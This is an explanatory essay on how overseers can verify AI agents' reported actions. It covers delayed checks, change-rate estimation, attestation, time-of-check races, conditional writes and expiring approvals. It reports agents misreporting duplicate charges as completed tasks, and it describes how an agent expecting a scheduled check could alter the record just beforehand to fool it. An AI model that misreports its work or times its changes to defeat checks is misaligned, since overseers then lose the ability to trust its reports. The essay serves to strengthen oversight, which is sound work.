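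An overseer who resends a missing charge makes the same mistake as these agents. An early "not found" is weak evidence of failure, because she would often see it even if the charge had worked. Resending can then create the second charge she was trying to prevent. She should record the verdict as "unknown", look up the original request, and query again once the service's maximum delay has passed. If the charge can't wait, she can resend it with the original key while the service still holds that key.

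The agent's report is unlikely to mention a duplicate that already exists. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed. The transcript may not show the duplicate either, because some software resends timed-out requests without notifying the model. When Li added such automatic retries, the share of runs with exactly the intended effects fell from 72% to 50%. Only one call was visible to the model each time, however many the service had received.

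## What a query run again later can show

Once the service's maximum delay has passed, the overseer can rule out that the agent's write exists but isn't visible yet. But each extra hour gives colleagues another chance to change the price of item 118, and by the next day her query may mostly show their changes. The more often they change the price, the faster the check loses its value, and a small probability model makes this relationship exact.

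### A model with two rates

Let P be the condition "item 118 costs 40". The overseer wants to know whether P was true just after the agent finished at 14:03, but she can only query the price d hours later.

In the model, other people make P false at a constant rate a and true at a constant rate b, and what happens next depends only on whether P is true now. Mathematicians call this a telegraph process. Suppose P is the claim that the price is 40, a is 0.1 per hour, and b is 0.02 per hour. On average, a price of 40 lasts ten hours before somebody changes it, and when the price is not 40, it takes fifty hours before somebody sets it to 40.

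Let p(t) be the chance that the price is 40 at t hours after the action. The price will be 40 a short time h later if it was 40 and nobody changed it, or if it was something else and somebody set it to 40:

p(t + h) = p(t)(1 − ah) + (1 − p(t))bh

So p changes at the rate b − (a + b)p(t). It stops changing when it reaches b/(a + b), which the model calls s. This is the share of the time that the price is 40 in the long run, whatever the agent did. With these rates, s is one sixth. Any gap between p and s shrinks at the rate a + b, so after d hours only a fraction e^(−(a + b)d) of it is left. That gives the chance that P holds when the overseer looks:

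- If P held just after the action: s + (1 − s)e^(−(a + b)d)
- If it did not: s(1 − e^(−(a + b)d))

The difference between these two chances is exactly e^(−(a + b)d). With the rates above, it halves about every 5.8 hours. Both rates matter equally, so colleagues who often set the price to 40 weaken the check as much as colleagues who change it to something else equally often.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

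The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable that result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The claim here is that the price was 40 just after the agent finished. Writing E for e^(−(a + b)d), the ratios are:

- For a pass: (s + (1 − s)E) / (s(1 − E))
- For a fail: (1 − s)(1 − E) / (1 − s(1 − E))

Suppose the overseer thought the claim was 80% likely to be true before she looked, which is odds of 4 to 1. After one hour, the query passes 90.6% of the time if the claim is true and 1.9% of the time if it is false. A pass is therefore about 48 times as likely if the claim is true, so she multiplies the odds by 48 to get 192 to 1, or 99.5%. A fail is 0.096 times as likely if the claim is true, which lowers the odds to 0.38 to 1, or 28%.

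| Delay | Pass, if the claim is true | Pass, if the claim is false | Probability of the claim after a pass | Probability of the claim after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90.6% | 1.9% | 99.5% | 28% |
| 3 hours | 74.8% | 5.0% | 98.3% | 51% |
| 8 hours | 48.6% | 10.3% | 95.0% | 70% |
| 24 hours | 21.3% | 15.7% | 84% | 79% |

After 24 hours the query is nearly worthless. The overseer started at 80%, and she ends at 84% or 79%.

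In this example, a fail loses its value as evidence faster than a pass, because colleagues are more likely to move the price away from 40 than back to it. The 17:00 query ran after a delay of about three hours. A pass then would still have been strong evidence for the agent's claim, but the fail the overseer got leaves the claim about as likely as not.

She learned slightly more than "fail" because the query returned a number. The model treats 45 and 50 the same, but a reading of 50, the old price, should be stronger evidence against the agent.

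The 80% also needs a basis, ideally a record of how often this agent's reports were true when somebody checked them right away. Agents differ a lot in this. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared agents with and without a check of the postcondition before their final statement. Across 144 matched pairs of runs, the check improved a pooled score for correct final claims by 0.28. It made no difference to the agent built on a GPT model, which was already cautious enough to avoid the false claims the check was meant to catch. An overseer who uses the same prior for both kinds of agent will be wrong about at least one.

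### When one result is enough

If nobody else could have made P true, b and s are both zero and a false claim can never produce a pass. A pass at any later time therefore proves that P held just after the action. A fail shows very little. With a at 0.1 per hour, a true claim would fail a 24-hour check 91% of the time, so a fail lowers the probability that the claim is true only from 80% to 78%.

An overseer could give the agent a random reference number at the start of the task and ask it to save the number in the record's notes, in the same write as the price. Nobody else knows the number, so if it is there the next day, the agent made that write. If the number is missing, a colleague may have cleared the notes.

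Suppose instead that nobody could have undone P. Then a is zero and a true claim can never fail, so a late fail refutes the claim. The permanent list of sent messages described earlier is an example, because "the message is on the list" is a stable property. A pass is weaker evidence. With b at 0.02 per hour, 38% of false claims would pass after 24 hours because somebody else had made P true, so a pass raises the probability that the claim is true only from 80% to 91%.

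The condition that nobody else could have made the change is strict, and it isn't met just because others rarely make it. If colleagues set the price to 40 only once in a thousand hours on average, a pass after 24 hours makes the agent's claim about 98% likely to be true. That's good evidence, but about one in fifty claims with that result would still be false.

### Asking the same question again

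An overseer who isn't satisfied with a 24-hour check might repeat it. Suppose she queries the price ten times, a minute apart, and gets 40 every time. If she treats the results as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds by the ratio for a pass, 1.36, ten times and conclude that the claim is 98.8% likely, when the right answer is still 84%.

Each query examines the current price, not the agent's action itself, and the action can affect the second reading only through the price at the first. Once the overseer knows the first price, she can learn from the second what happened during the minute in between, but nothing more about 14:03. This follows from the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory. If each stage of a chain depends only on the stage before it, no later stage can contain more information about the start than an earlier one does.

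So in this model only the earliest reading counts. If the overseer has a copy of the product page that a customer happened to save at 14:10, queries run the next day add no evidence about this particular claim, however many there are. Asking five colleagues to look won't help either if they all look at the same record.

Repeated queries can reveal random errors in the query itself. A series of them also shows how often the price changes, which the overseer needs to know to use the model.

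### Where the model breaks down

In an office, other people's edits often depend on whether the agent succeeded, but the model assumes they don't. A colleague who knows that item 118 should be on sale and sees it still listed at 50 may well set it to 40 himself. b is then highest when the agent failed, so a pass is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

Constant rates are also a simplification. If a scheduled program restores every price at midnight, a check at 23:00 can show whether the agent changed a price, but a check at 01:00 can't. The reset also means that separate records don't provide independent evidence. If the agent changed ten prices and all ten have their old values the next morning, the cause may be one midnight reset rather than ten failures.

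An agent that expects a check can defeat it. Suppose the agent wrote nothing at 14:03, knows that the overseer will check at 17:00, and sets the price at 16:55. A false claim then passes about as often as a true one, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 or lower. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes malware that does the same on electricity sensors. It alters a sensor's software to report false measurements, then restores the original software just before the operator's scheduled check. Checking at random times doesn't fully solve this, since the malware can also erase itself when it detects an incoming request. For an agent, the simplest remedy is to withdraw its write access as soon as it reports.

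*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists changing "the object being evaluated" among the ways an agent can make a failed action look successful. It also warns that the measurement itself can be wrong, as when a laboratory sensor gives a plausible number after its calibration has gone wrong. Even a modest error rate weakens the evidence considerably. If the price query returns the wrong verdict one time in twenty, the ratio for a pass after one hour drops from 48 to 13, and a fail leaves the claim at 37% instead of 28%.

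Faulty queries are common on the web. In October 2026, Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program of the kind that agents use (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026). About 60% returned status code 200, which is supposed to mean success. According to automatic labels, 20.9% of these responses lacked the page's main content. Those responses contained, for example, a bot test, an error message, or an empty frame that a browser would have filled in. A language model's review of a sample of the labels suggested that the 20.9% figure is somewhat too high.

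Errors like these can look just like drift. Zhang took web pages whose text in 2023 had supported a particular claim and checked whether they still did. When every 200 response counted as the page, 21.9% seemed to have lost the supporting content. With the bad responses removed, the figure was 5.8%. Of the 274 apparent changes, 217 were failures to read the page. (A language model judged whether each page still supported its claim, so its own errors may account for part of the gap.)

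As a control, Zhang also requested random addresses that didn't exist, and 13.1% of the sites that responded returned a 200 anyway. An overseer could usefully do the same by asking for the price of an item number that the shop has never used. If a price comes back, her query is broken. If she suspects a fault, trying a different route to the data is better than repeating the query, because many faults will recur. Among the pages that openly refused Zhang's simple program, 43.5% returned a 200 to a full browser.

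### Estimating how fast things change

The overseer needs values for a and b. Checking the price regularly and counting the changes gives rates that are too low, because each check can reveal at most one change, however many there were.

The classic work on this problem comes from search engines, which have to decide how often to revisit a page. In the Stanford thesis *Crawling the Web*, Cho (2001) examined about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. More than 20% of the pages had changed at every visit, so daily visits couldn't show whether they changed once a day or fifty times. More than half of the pages on university and government sites never changed during the study. For pages that changed every ten or twenty days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched what would be expected if changes happened at random at a constant average rate. The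 study couldn't test this for the fastest-changing pages because it visited only once a day, or for the slowest because it lasted only four months.

Cho calculated the size of the undercount. Let r be the average number of changes between two visits. If changes occur at a constant rate, the chance of no change between visits is e^(−r), so a visit detects a change with probability 1 − e^(−r), which is always less than r. For a page that changes once a week on average and is visited every two weeks, r is 2, but each visit detects an average of only 0.86 changes, so the simple count is 57% too low. More visits at the same interval don't help, because they miss the same share of changes.

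The correction is to count the visits that found no change. If X̄ of n visits found the page unchanged, Cho estimates r as

−ln((X̄ + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where ln is the natural logarithm, and the two halves prevent an infinite answer when every visit finds a change. With 70 unchanged visits out of 100, the simple count gives 0.30 changes per visit, and the corrected formula gives 0.35. Visiting very often isn't the best use of a small number of visits, since most of them will find nothing. For ten visits to a page that probably changes weekly, Cho recommends one about every ten days.

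Irregular visits need a different calculation, because a change found after one hour indicates a faster rate than a change found after ten. In Cho's example, four visits over 20 hours detect changes after gaps of 6 and 3 hours but none after gaps of 4 and 7. The rate that makes these observations most probable is 2.67 changes per 20 hours, more than the two detected.

For item 118 the overseer needs two rates instead of one, but the same idea works. Suppose she looks every h hours. Let u be the share of intervals starting at 40 that end at another price, and v the share of intervals starting at another price that end at 40. Solving the model's two formulas gives

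a + b = −ln(1 − u − v) / h

and she divides this total between a and b in the ratio of u to v.

With the rates used above and one look a day, u would be about 79% and v about 16%. An overseer who divided u by 24 hours would estimate a at 0.033 per hour, a third of its true value. If she made the same mistake with b and used both rates in the model, she would conclude that the claim was 95% likely after a pass at 24 hours and 69% likely after a fail, when the right figures are 84% and 79%. Undercounting changes therefore makes late checks look much more informative than they are.

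The formula corrects this on average, but daily looks are too infrequent for a reliable estimate. If v happened to be 20% instead of 16%, the estimate of a + b would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. Looking every hour for a few days would work far better.

The change rate is also hard to estimate for a record that never changes during the observation period. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) points out that the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is unstable when no visit finds a change, and also when every visit does. When no visit finds a change, the estimate is zero, and an overseer who believed it would treat every late check as conclusive. But a price that did not change for 480 hours is still compatible with a rate of about 0.006 changes per hour, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time.

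Li, Cline and Loguinov, in *Temporal Update Dynamics under Blind Sampling*, show that all the earlier methods they examined for estimating changes from periodic checks are biased unless changes arrive at random with a constant rate or the checks become infinitely frequent. A price that somebody updates every weekday at 15:00 doesn't change at random, and no real overseer can check infinitely often. A history of changes is much better where one exists, but even the date of the last change helps a great deal. In Cho's example of a page that changes weekly and gets five monthly visits, the estimate is 43% too low on average without that date, and the error almost disappears with it.

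Borrowing a rate from somewhere else is risky, because published figures for web content vary enormously with what they count:

- **Pages that disappear.** Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a finding by the Pew Research Center that 38% of pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later.
- **Addresses that drop out of a crawl.** *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the turnover of addresses on German university sites at about 27% a year. At that pace, only 4% would survive ten years.
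- **Any change in the text.** Klein and Van de Sompel found that as much as 75% of the web content cited in scholarly articles had changed to some degree within three years.
- **Loss of a particular fact.** Zhang's 5.8%, also over about three years, counts only pages that no longer supported a specific claim. It leaves out pages that had died or refused the request.

The 75% and the 5.8% differ partly because most edits to a page don't change any given fact on it. The same is true of a database record. If the shop updates the stock level of item 118 at every sale, the record's version number may rise fifty times a day while the price stays the same. The overseer should count changes to her postcondition rather than to the whole record.

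She also shouldn't expect one rate to fit every record. *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving* (Garapati and Alam, 2026) describes a system built at the Internet Archive that uses how much each site's content has been changing to predict how soon to revisit it. The predicted interval ranges from one hour to thirty days.

### Proving that nothing has changed

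This estimation is unnecessary if the overseer can show that nobody has written to the record since the agent finished. The price at 17:00 is then the same as the price just after 14:03, so the later check is as good as an immediate one, and a fail becomes as conclusive as a pass. If the price is 45 at 17:00, it was also 45 when the agent reported success, so the report is false.

Two matching readings don't prove that the price stayed the same between them, because it may have changed and changed back. Programmers call this the ABA problem, after a value that goes from A to B and back to A. At the rates in the model, the price would have changed between readings in about 1% of matching pairs taken three hours apart and 57% of those taken 24 hours apart.

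Comparing checksums has the same weakness. A checksum is a short code computed from a text, and for practical purposes two different texts never share one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) examines why AI search tools cite some websites more on one day than on the next. To find out whether the websites had changed, the study compared daily checksums of their pages and counted a page as unchanged if they matched. Matching checksums show that the text was the same at both times, but the comparison would miss an edit made after one check and reversed before the next.

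An unchanged version number avoids the ABA problem, in which a value changes and then changes back between two readings, and so does a time of last modification. If the database gives 14:03 as the time of the last write to item 118, the overseer can tell that the item hasn't changed since then without needing an earlier reading.

Either mark is only as reliable as the system that maintains it. If the agent can edit the "last modified" column, it can change the price at 16:55 and record the time as 14:03. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's RATA system shows what a trustworthy mark requires when an attacker controls all the ordinary software on a device.

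RATA builds on remote attestation, a way to check a device's software from a distance. A verifier sends the device a random number. The device computes a code from that number, the contents of its program memory and a secret key, and the verifier compares this with the code that the correct software would produce. The result describes the memory only at the time of the check, so malware that is installed and removed between checks goes undetected.

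Checking more often is a poor solution. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon consider malware that needs a million processor cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself. To be sure of catching it, the device could leave no more than a million cycles between checks. But one check of a small 4-kilobyte memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so the device would spend almost 80% of its time on checks. Faster malware would increase that share.

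RATA instead adds a small piece of hardware that detects writes to program memory. At each write, it copies the current time from a protected clock into a reserved part of that memory. Software can read this time but can't change it, and any attempt resets the device. Because the attestation covers the reserved area, malware can't forge the time in the response either. The verifier compares this time with that of the last authorised update. Malware that erased itself perfectly would still leave a later time, since erasing is also a write.

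Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA uses the challenges in place of timestamps. After any write to memory, the hardware stores the challenge from the next genuine request. If the stored challenge is still the one from Monday's check, the memory hasn't changed since then. A newer challenge means the memory has changed, though the verifier can't tell exactly when.

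This version works only if challenges never repeat. If the hardware stored a simple "changed" flag instead of the challenge, the mark left by a new infection could match the mark from before it, because the flag has only two values. This is the ABA problem again. The device must also confirm that each request comes from the real verifier. Otherwise, malware could send itself an old challenge after making its changes, and the stored mark would look as if nothing had happened.

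The protection adds little to the chip's logic, 1.4% for the version with a clock and 3.8% for the version without one. It also makes checks faster, because once the verifier knows what the memory contains, later checks need to cover only the 32-byte mark. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that these later checks take about 50 milliseconds on a device with 8 kilobytes of program memory, compared with one second for a full check.

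De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon prove that RATA is secure, assuming that the underlying attestation is secure and nobody tampers with the hardware. But RATA covers only program memory, so it doesn't detect an attack that works entirely through the device's data. A shop's item records have a similar limitation if the checkout applies discounts from a separate table. The record for item 118 could be unchanged since 14:03 while customers pay a different price from the one it lists.

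Last-modification times can also be combined across several systems. Malware could move between sensors to avoid the checks, so the verifier has to establish whether all of them were clean at the same time. Suppose three sensors pass, their last modifications were at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and the verifier sent its requests from 14:00 onwards. All three must have been in their current, correct state from 11:00 to 14:00. An overseer can apply the same reasoning to a task that involved several records.

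A last-modification time lasts only until the next write. If a colleague changed item 118 to 45 at 15:10, that time replaces the earlier 14:03, which could have supported the agent's report. The overseer then knows that the 45 she reads dates from 15:10 and is not evidence of what the agent did. To find the earlier price, she needs a system that keeps previous versions or a log of every write.

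## Changes between a check and the act that relies on it

The checks described so far examine something an agent has already done, so a later change can only hide the evidence. When a person or program checks a system to decide what to do next, a change after the check can make the decision wrong.

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) defines a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race as a flaw in which a program checks a characteristic of an object and then acts as if that characteristic still holds when it no longer does.

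The main example is a program that can write to every file on a computer and saves data for an ordinary user. It should write only to files that the user could change. So it checks whether the user may write to notes.txt and, if the check passes, opens notes.txt and writes. If the name notes.txt is switched to a different file after the check but before the program opens the file, the program writes to a file whose permissions it never checked.

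This can happen because the operating system looks up a file name again each time a program uses it. When a program opens a file, however, the system gives the program a number called a file descriptor, which stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. A program that opens the file first, then checks and writes through the descriptor, can't end up with a different file, though somebody could still change the file's contents.

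According to Bishop and Dilger, the race can do harm only if there is an interval between the check and the act, and somebody can change what the act depends on during that interval. The remedies below shorten or remove the interval, prevent other people from making changes during it, or stop the act if something has changed.

### Two places where the race occurs

The data an agent relies on can change before it acts. Suppose it reads item 118 at 14:00 and gets a price of 50. At 14:02, while the model is still processing, a colleague sets the price to 38 for a promotion. At 14:03 the agent writes 40, overwriting a newer decision that it never saw. Its report is true and the postcondition holds, so an overseer who checks the price will find nothing wrong.

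After the agent has finished, the system can still change between an overseer's check and her acting on it. If she confirms a price of 40 at 14:05 and a colleague changes it at 15:10, the shelf labels she prints at 17:00 showing 40 will be wrong, even though her check was sound. The same can happen when she approves an action and the agent carries it out much later.

Most of these races are accidents, and they happen more often when the gap between the check and the act is longer. If colleagues change a price once every ten hours on average, the chance of a change during a six-second gap is about 1 in 6,000. If the agent waits 15 hours overnight for an approval, the chance rises to 78%. But an attacker can time a change to fall inside the gap, however rare accidental changes are.

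*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, on a database that another program was also changing. One method checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step. When the researchers timed the other program's changes to fall between those two steps, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When the changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe.

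### How often agents leave a gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the race in ordinary agent tasks involving banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They started with 97 tasks from an existing collection and kept the 66 suitable ones, all with at least two tool calls. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task and judged that 56 tasks contained a possible race, because an early call read something and a later one assumed that it had not changed. The count does not measure how often such a change actually did harm.

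They then tried three defences on an agent built on GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompts to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of plans with a possible race from 55 to 53. The second defence was a detector that used GPT-4o to list, from the tools' descriptions, the pairs of calls that could race, and then halted any agent about to make such a pair. It found 25% of the races in the reference sequences and 14% of those in the agent's real plans. Whether two calls race depends on how the agent uses the first result, which a tool's description doesn't show.

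The third defence combined a risky pair of tools into one, which removed the model's reasoning step between the two calls. This cut the average gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a possible race fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is puzzlingly low, because 55 of the 66 plans contained one. A detector that finds 14% of 55 races would flag about eight tasks, or 12% of 66, so the 12% may include only the races that the detector found. The improvement would then be about three tasks.

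GPT-4o dates from 2024, and research on newer models is sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found only two about TOCTOU races. One later measurement suggests that better models still leave a substantial gap between check and action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay between the screenshot and the resulting click or keystroke averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

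Web pages often change during a gap of that length. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe a news site that loads an advertisement shortly after the rest of the page, so a click meant for the article lands on the advertisement. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. On some pages a button moved or was covered, on others a value such as a ticket price changed, and on others a time-limited step, such as entering a one-time code, expired.

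All ten agents failed at least one of these three kinds of test. Three agents handled the moving buttons because they identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. But they still failed when a value changed or a step expired. For example, an agent told to buy a ticket for at most $600 would see a price of $500, then press the correct button after the price had risen to $700. The results show how agents cope with changes but not how often changes occur, because the researchers chose pages that change.

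### Writing only if the record is unchanged

The agent that overwrote the promotional price could have avoided this with a conditional write:

1. The agent's software reads item 118 and receives a price of 50 and version number 7.
2. The model decides that the price should be 40.
3. The software sends the request "set the price to 40 if the version is still 7".
4. The database compares the version and writes the price in one indivisible step. If the version is still 7, the price becomes 40 and the version becomes 8. Otherwise, the database changes nothing and reports a conflict.

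A compare-and-set operation writes a change only if the current value or version matches the one read earlier. Many web services offer it through the HTTP header If-Match. The service sends a version tag with each reading, the client returns the tag with its write, and the service refuses the write if the tag is out of date. Comparing versions instead of values such as prices also catches a change that somebody has since reversed.

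The main drawback is that any change to the record blocks the write, even a corrected spelling in the item's description. The write can instead depend on only the conditions that matter, as in "set the price to 40 if it is still 50 and the item isn't in a promotion". Zheng and colleagues tested each of these methods in 3,520 trials. If a method left a gap between the check and the write, they timed the changes to fall inside it. About 45% of the trials included a harmful change and another 45% a harmless one.

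| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked | Safe completions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Write if the version is unchanged | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Write if the conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Strict transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
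| Lock the record first | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The percentages are shares of all trials, and a trial counts as a safe completion even if the other program produced the right result. When the change was harmless, the version check blocked 80% of writes and the condition check blocked none.

The condition check can catch only the dangers that its list of conditions covers. Five further tests involved dangers outside that list, such as an expired approval, and the condition check allowed all five. The version check stopped three but missed the two in which the change was in another table.

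*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by using a new version number as a reason to recheck the conditions. In its example, an agent proposes a refund of £80 when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. Meanwhile, the customer's display name may change, the limit may drop to £90 or £50, or another worker may issue the refund. Each of these changes raises a version number, but only the £50 limit and the other worker's refund should stop the payment. The prototype gave the intended answer in all 15 test cases, each repeated thousands of times. But developers wrote the conditions by hand, so the tests don't show that an agent could identify them itself.

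A version check also depends on what records the version number. When Zheng and colleagues had the model copy the version into its request, the small model Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of cases. For example, if the model sees version 7 but writes 8, and someone else's change then moves the record to version 8, the check passes and the agent overwrites that change. These copying errors led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's trials. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the version.

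Checking only the record the agent writes can miss a race between two agents. *CoAgent* (2026) describes one agent that repairs the faulty programs on a group of servers while another sets up a trial copy of a program. The first agent lists the programs before the trial copy exists, so it doesn't repair the copy. The second reads the faulty version before the repair and builds the copy from it. Neither agent overwrites the other's work, but the trial copy still has the fault. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) addresses this problem for shared files by checking the versions of everything the agent has read as well as the file it wants to change.

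After a conflict, the agent has to decide whether to retry. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in situations where no retry was safe. The models retried after 48.2% of blocked actions when the conflict message reported only that the version had changed and they could read only an out-of-date copy. They retried after 5.2% when the message indicated that a required condition had failed and included the current state. Naming the failed condition reduced the rate to 1.6%.

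### Locks, leases and transactions

A lock prevents the conflict. The agent locks item 118 before reading it, decides on a price, writes it, and releases the lock. Colleagues who want to change the price have to wait until the agent releases the lock.

Waiting a few milliseconds for a program to release a lock is no problem, but *CoAgent* points out that agents may run for hours or days. If an agent crashes, its lock may remain until somebody removes it. An agent that works without a lock, however, may spend a long time on a plan only to have its write rejected. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore recommends taking a lock before reading when wasting a model call would be worse than losing the chance for agents to work on the same item at the same time.

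A lease is a lock that expires. Suppose the agent takes a ten-minute lease at 14:00 but gets stuck until 14:12. At 14:11 a colleague takes a new lease and changes the price, which the agent then overwrites when it resumes. To prevent this, the system can give each lease a higher number than the last, called a fencing token, but the database must then check the token sent with each write and refuse any that is lower than the highest it has received.

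A transaction groups several steps so that they take effect together or not at all. In the strictest mode, called serializable, the result must match one that the transactions could have produced by running one at a time. If the agent's software reads the price, checks it and writes the new one inside such a transaction, a conflicting change forces the software to start again. Like a lock, a transaction isn't practical to hold open while a model generates its output or a manager decides whether to approve the change, so the software should start it only after the decision is made.

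Weaker modes do not always prevent races. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an agent was allowed to delete a file's record only if nothing else referred to it. The delete request included this condition, which blocked the deletion when a reference already existed. But when another program was adding a reference at the same time, the deletion succeeded in all 100 trials, because the database checked the condition against a view of its data from before the reference appeared. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first prevented this and raised the median deletion time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

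Combining two tools into one doesn't create a transaction unless the underlying service runs both steps as a unit. In Lilienthal and Hong's test, a gap of 0.08 seconds remained, which is long enough for another program to make a change.

### Checking again at the last moment

Ordinary websites don't offer any of these protections to an outside agent. The agent can't lock a page or tell the browser to click only if the price is still $500, so the best it can do is check again immediately before acting.

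Jiang and colleagues built such a check for one of their ten agents. While the model decides what to do, the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. Just before the click, the software looks at this record, and if it finds a relevant change, it cancels the click and notifies the user. They ran all 14 cases ten times each. Without the check, the agent hit the race condition in every case, and warning it about page changes in its prompt made no difference. With the check, the agent never hit the race condition.

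The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and cut the gap from around ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds, which makes an accidental race unlikely but still possible. A cancelled click also leaves the task unfinished, and a page with rotating advertisements could keep stopping the agent needlessly. Xu tested a similar check that compares the screen just before the click with the earlier screenshot, and it was almost useless against changes that weren't visible.

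The same problem arises when one system holds the permission and another carries out the action. When Zheng and colleagues checked the permission first and then wrote to the database, 9.1% of writes were unsafe because somebody had withdrawn the permission in between. A version check on the database record doesn't detect this, since the record hasn't changed. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the receiving system has to check proof that the permission is still valid, such as a token or a lease. If it can't, they recommend recording that the race condition remains and not taking any irreversible action.

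### Tying an approval to what was approved

An approval can go wrong if the agent does something other than what the overseer approved, or if the situation changes before the agent acts.

A hash, which is a checksum designed to resist forgery, can prevent the agent from sending a different request from the one the overseer approved. The overseer sees the exact request, such as "change item 118 from 50 to 40 if the version is still 7", and the software stores its hash with her approval. Before sending a request, the software computes its hash and compares it with the stored one. If the agent has changed 40 to 4, or item 118 to item 181, the hashes won't match and the software blocks the request. The software must also mark the approval as used, or the agent could send the same request twice.

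However, even a harmless rewording of the request needs a new approval. The overseer also has to read the request itself, because the hash doesn't protect her from a misleading summary. The hash doesn't detect changes in the shop either. In this example, the version number catches those, because the database will reject the approved request if anyone has changed the item.

Where a conditional write isn't available, an approval can have an expiry time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in simulations of five systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. A checker approved actions that were acceptable at that moment. Eight simulation steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions were no longer acceptable, depending on the system.

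One method sets the lifetime of each approval by dividing the distance between the current reading and the permitted limit by the average recent change per step. Suppose an action is acceptable only while a network loses at most 10% of its messages. If the loss is now 6% and has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. This method reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

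A single age limit for all approvals is simpler but can be wasteful. In the sensor network, it lowered the average performance score from −960 to −1,200, while the calculated lifetimes left the score unchanged. However, the calculation can't predict a sudden jump, and the approvals in this experiment came from an exact rule, not from a person or a language model. Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval should include the situation and action checked, the time of the reading, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and what to do once the approval expires.

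### Acting without the evidence

None of these remedies helps if the agent never checked what it needed to know. An agent may refund the right charge by luck, and a check of the final state will count this as a success.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Each case specifies what the agent must establish before it acts. A program then checks the tool calls to see whether the agent got each fact from a suitable source and about the right thing. For example, if the agent has to refund one charge, reading the amount of another charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match.

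The tests covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two sets of surrounding software. On tasks that called for one action, in between 37.0% and 66.9% of the runs in which the agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. But once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations of model and software took the right action at least 93% of the time.

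The researchers also removed a decisive record from 43 cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents still acted in about half of the runs. When the user claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents apparently became more cautious, acting in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases.

### When to recheck something remembered

An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions may rely on a fact it checked weeks ago. It can't recheck everything before every action, so it needs a way to choose which facts to recheck.

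In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a memory's age and source aren't enough to decide whether an agent should act on it. Their example is a delivery address stored sixty days ago. It may be good enough for sending routine documents, but the agent should confirm it before sending something valuable.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong. A check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to send the parcel costs 20. Let L be the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address. The average costs are:

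- Sending without a check: 0.1L
- Checking, then sending only if the check confirms the address: 1 + (0.18 × 20) + 0.01L, or 4.6 + 0.01L
- Declining: 20

The 0.18 is the chance that the check rejects the address, rightly or wrongly, and the 0.01 is the chance that it confirms a wrong one. The agent should send the parcel unchecked if L is below about 51, check first if L is between 51 and 1,540, and decline to send it if L is higher. For parcels this valuable, even a confirmed address leaves too much risk, so paying for the check would be pointless.

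Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a system that makes this kind of calculation before each action and chooses further checks based on earlier results. They compared it with a version that didn't adapt its checks this way, using a simulated environment called ToolSandbox. Neither version approved a harmful action, but AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks. AMV-Guard avoided harmful actions partly because it approved and carried out an action in only 44% of cases.

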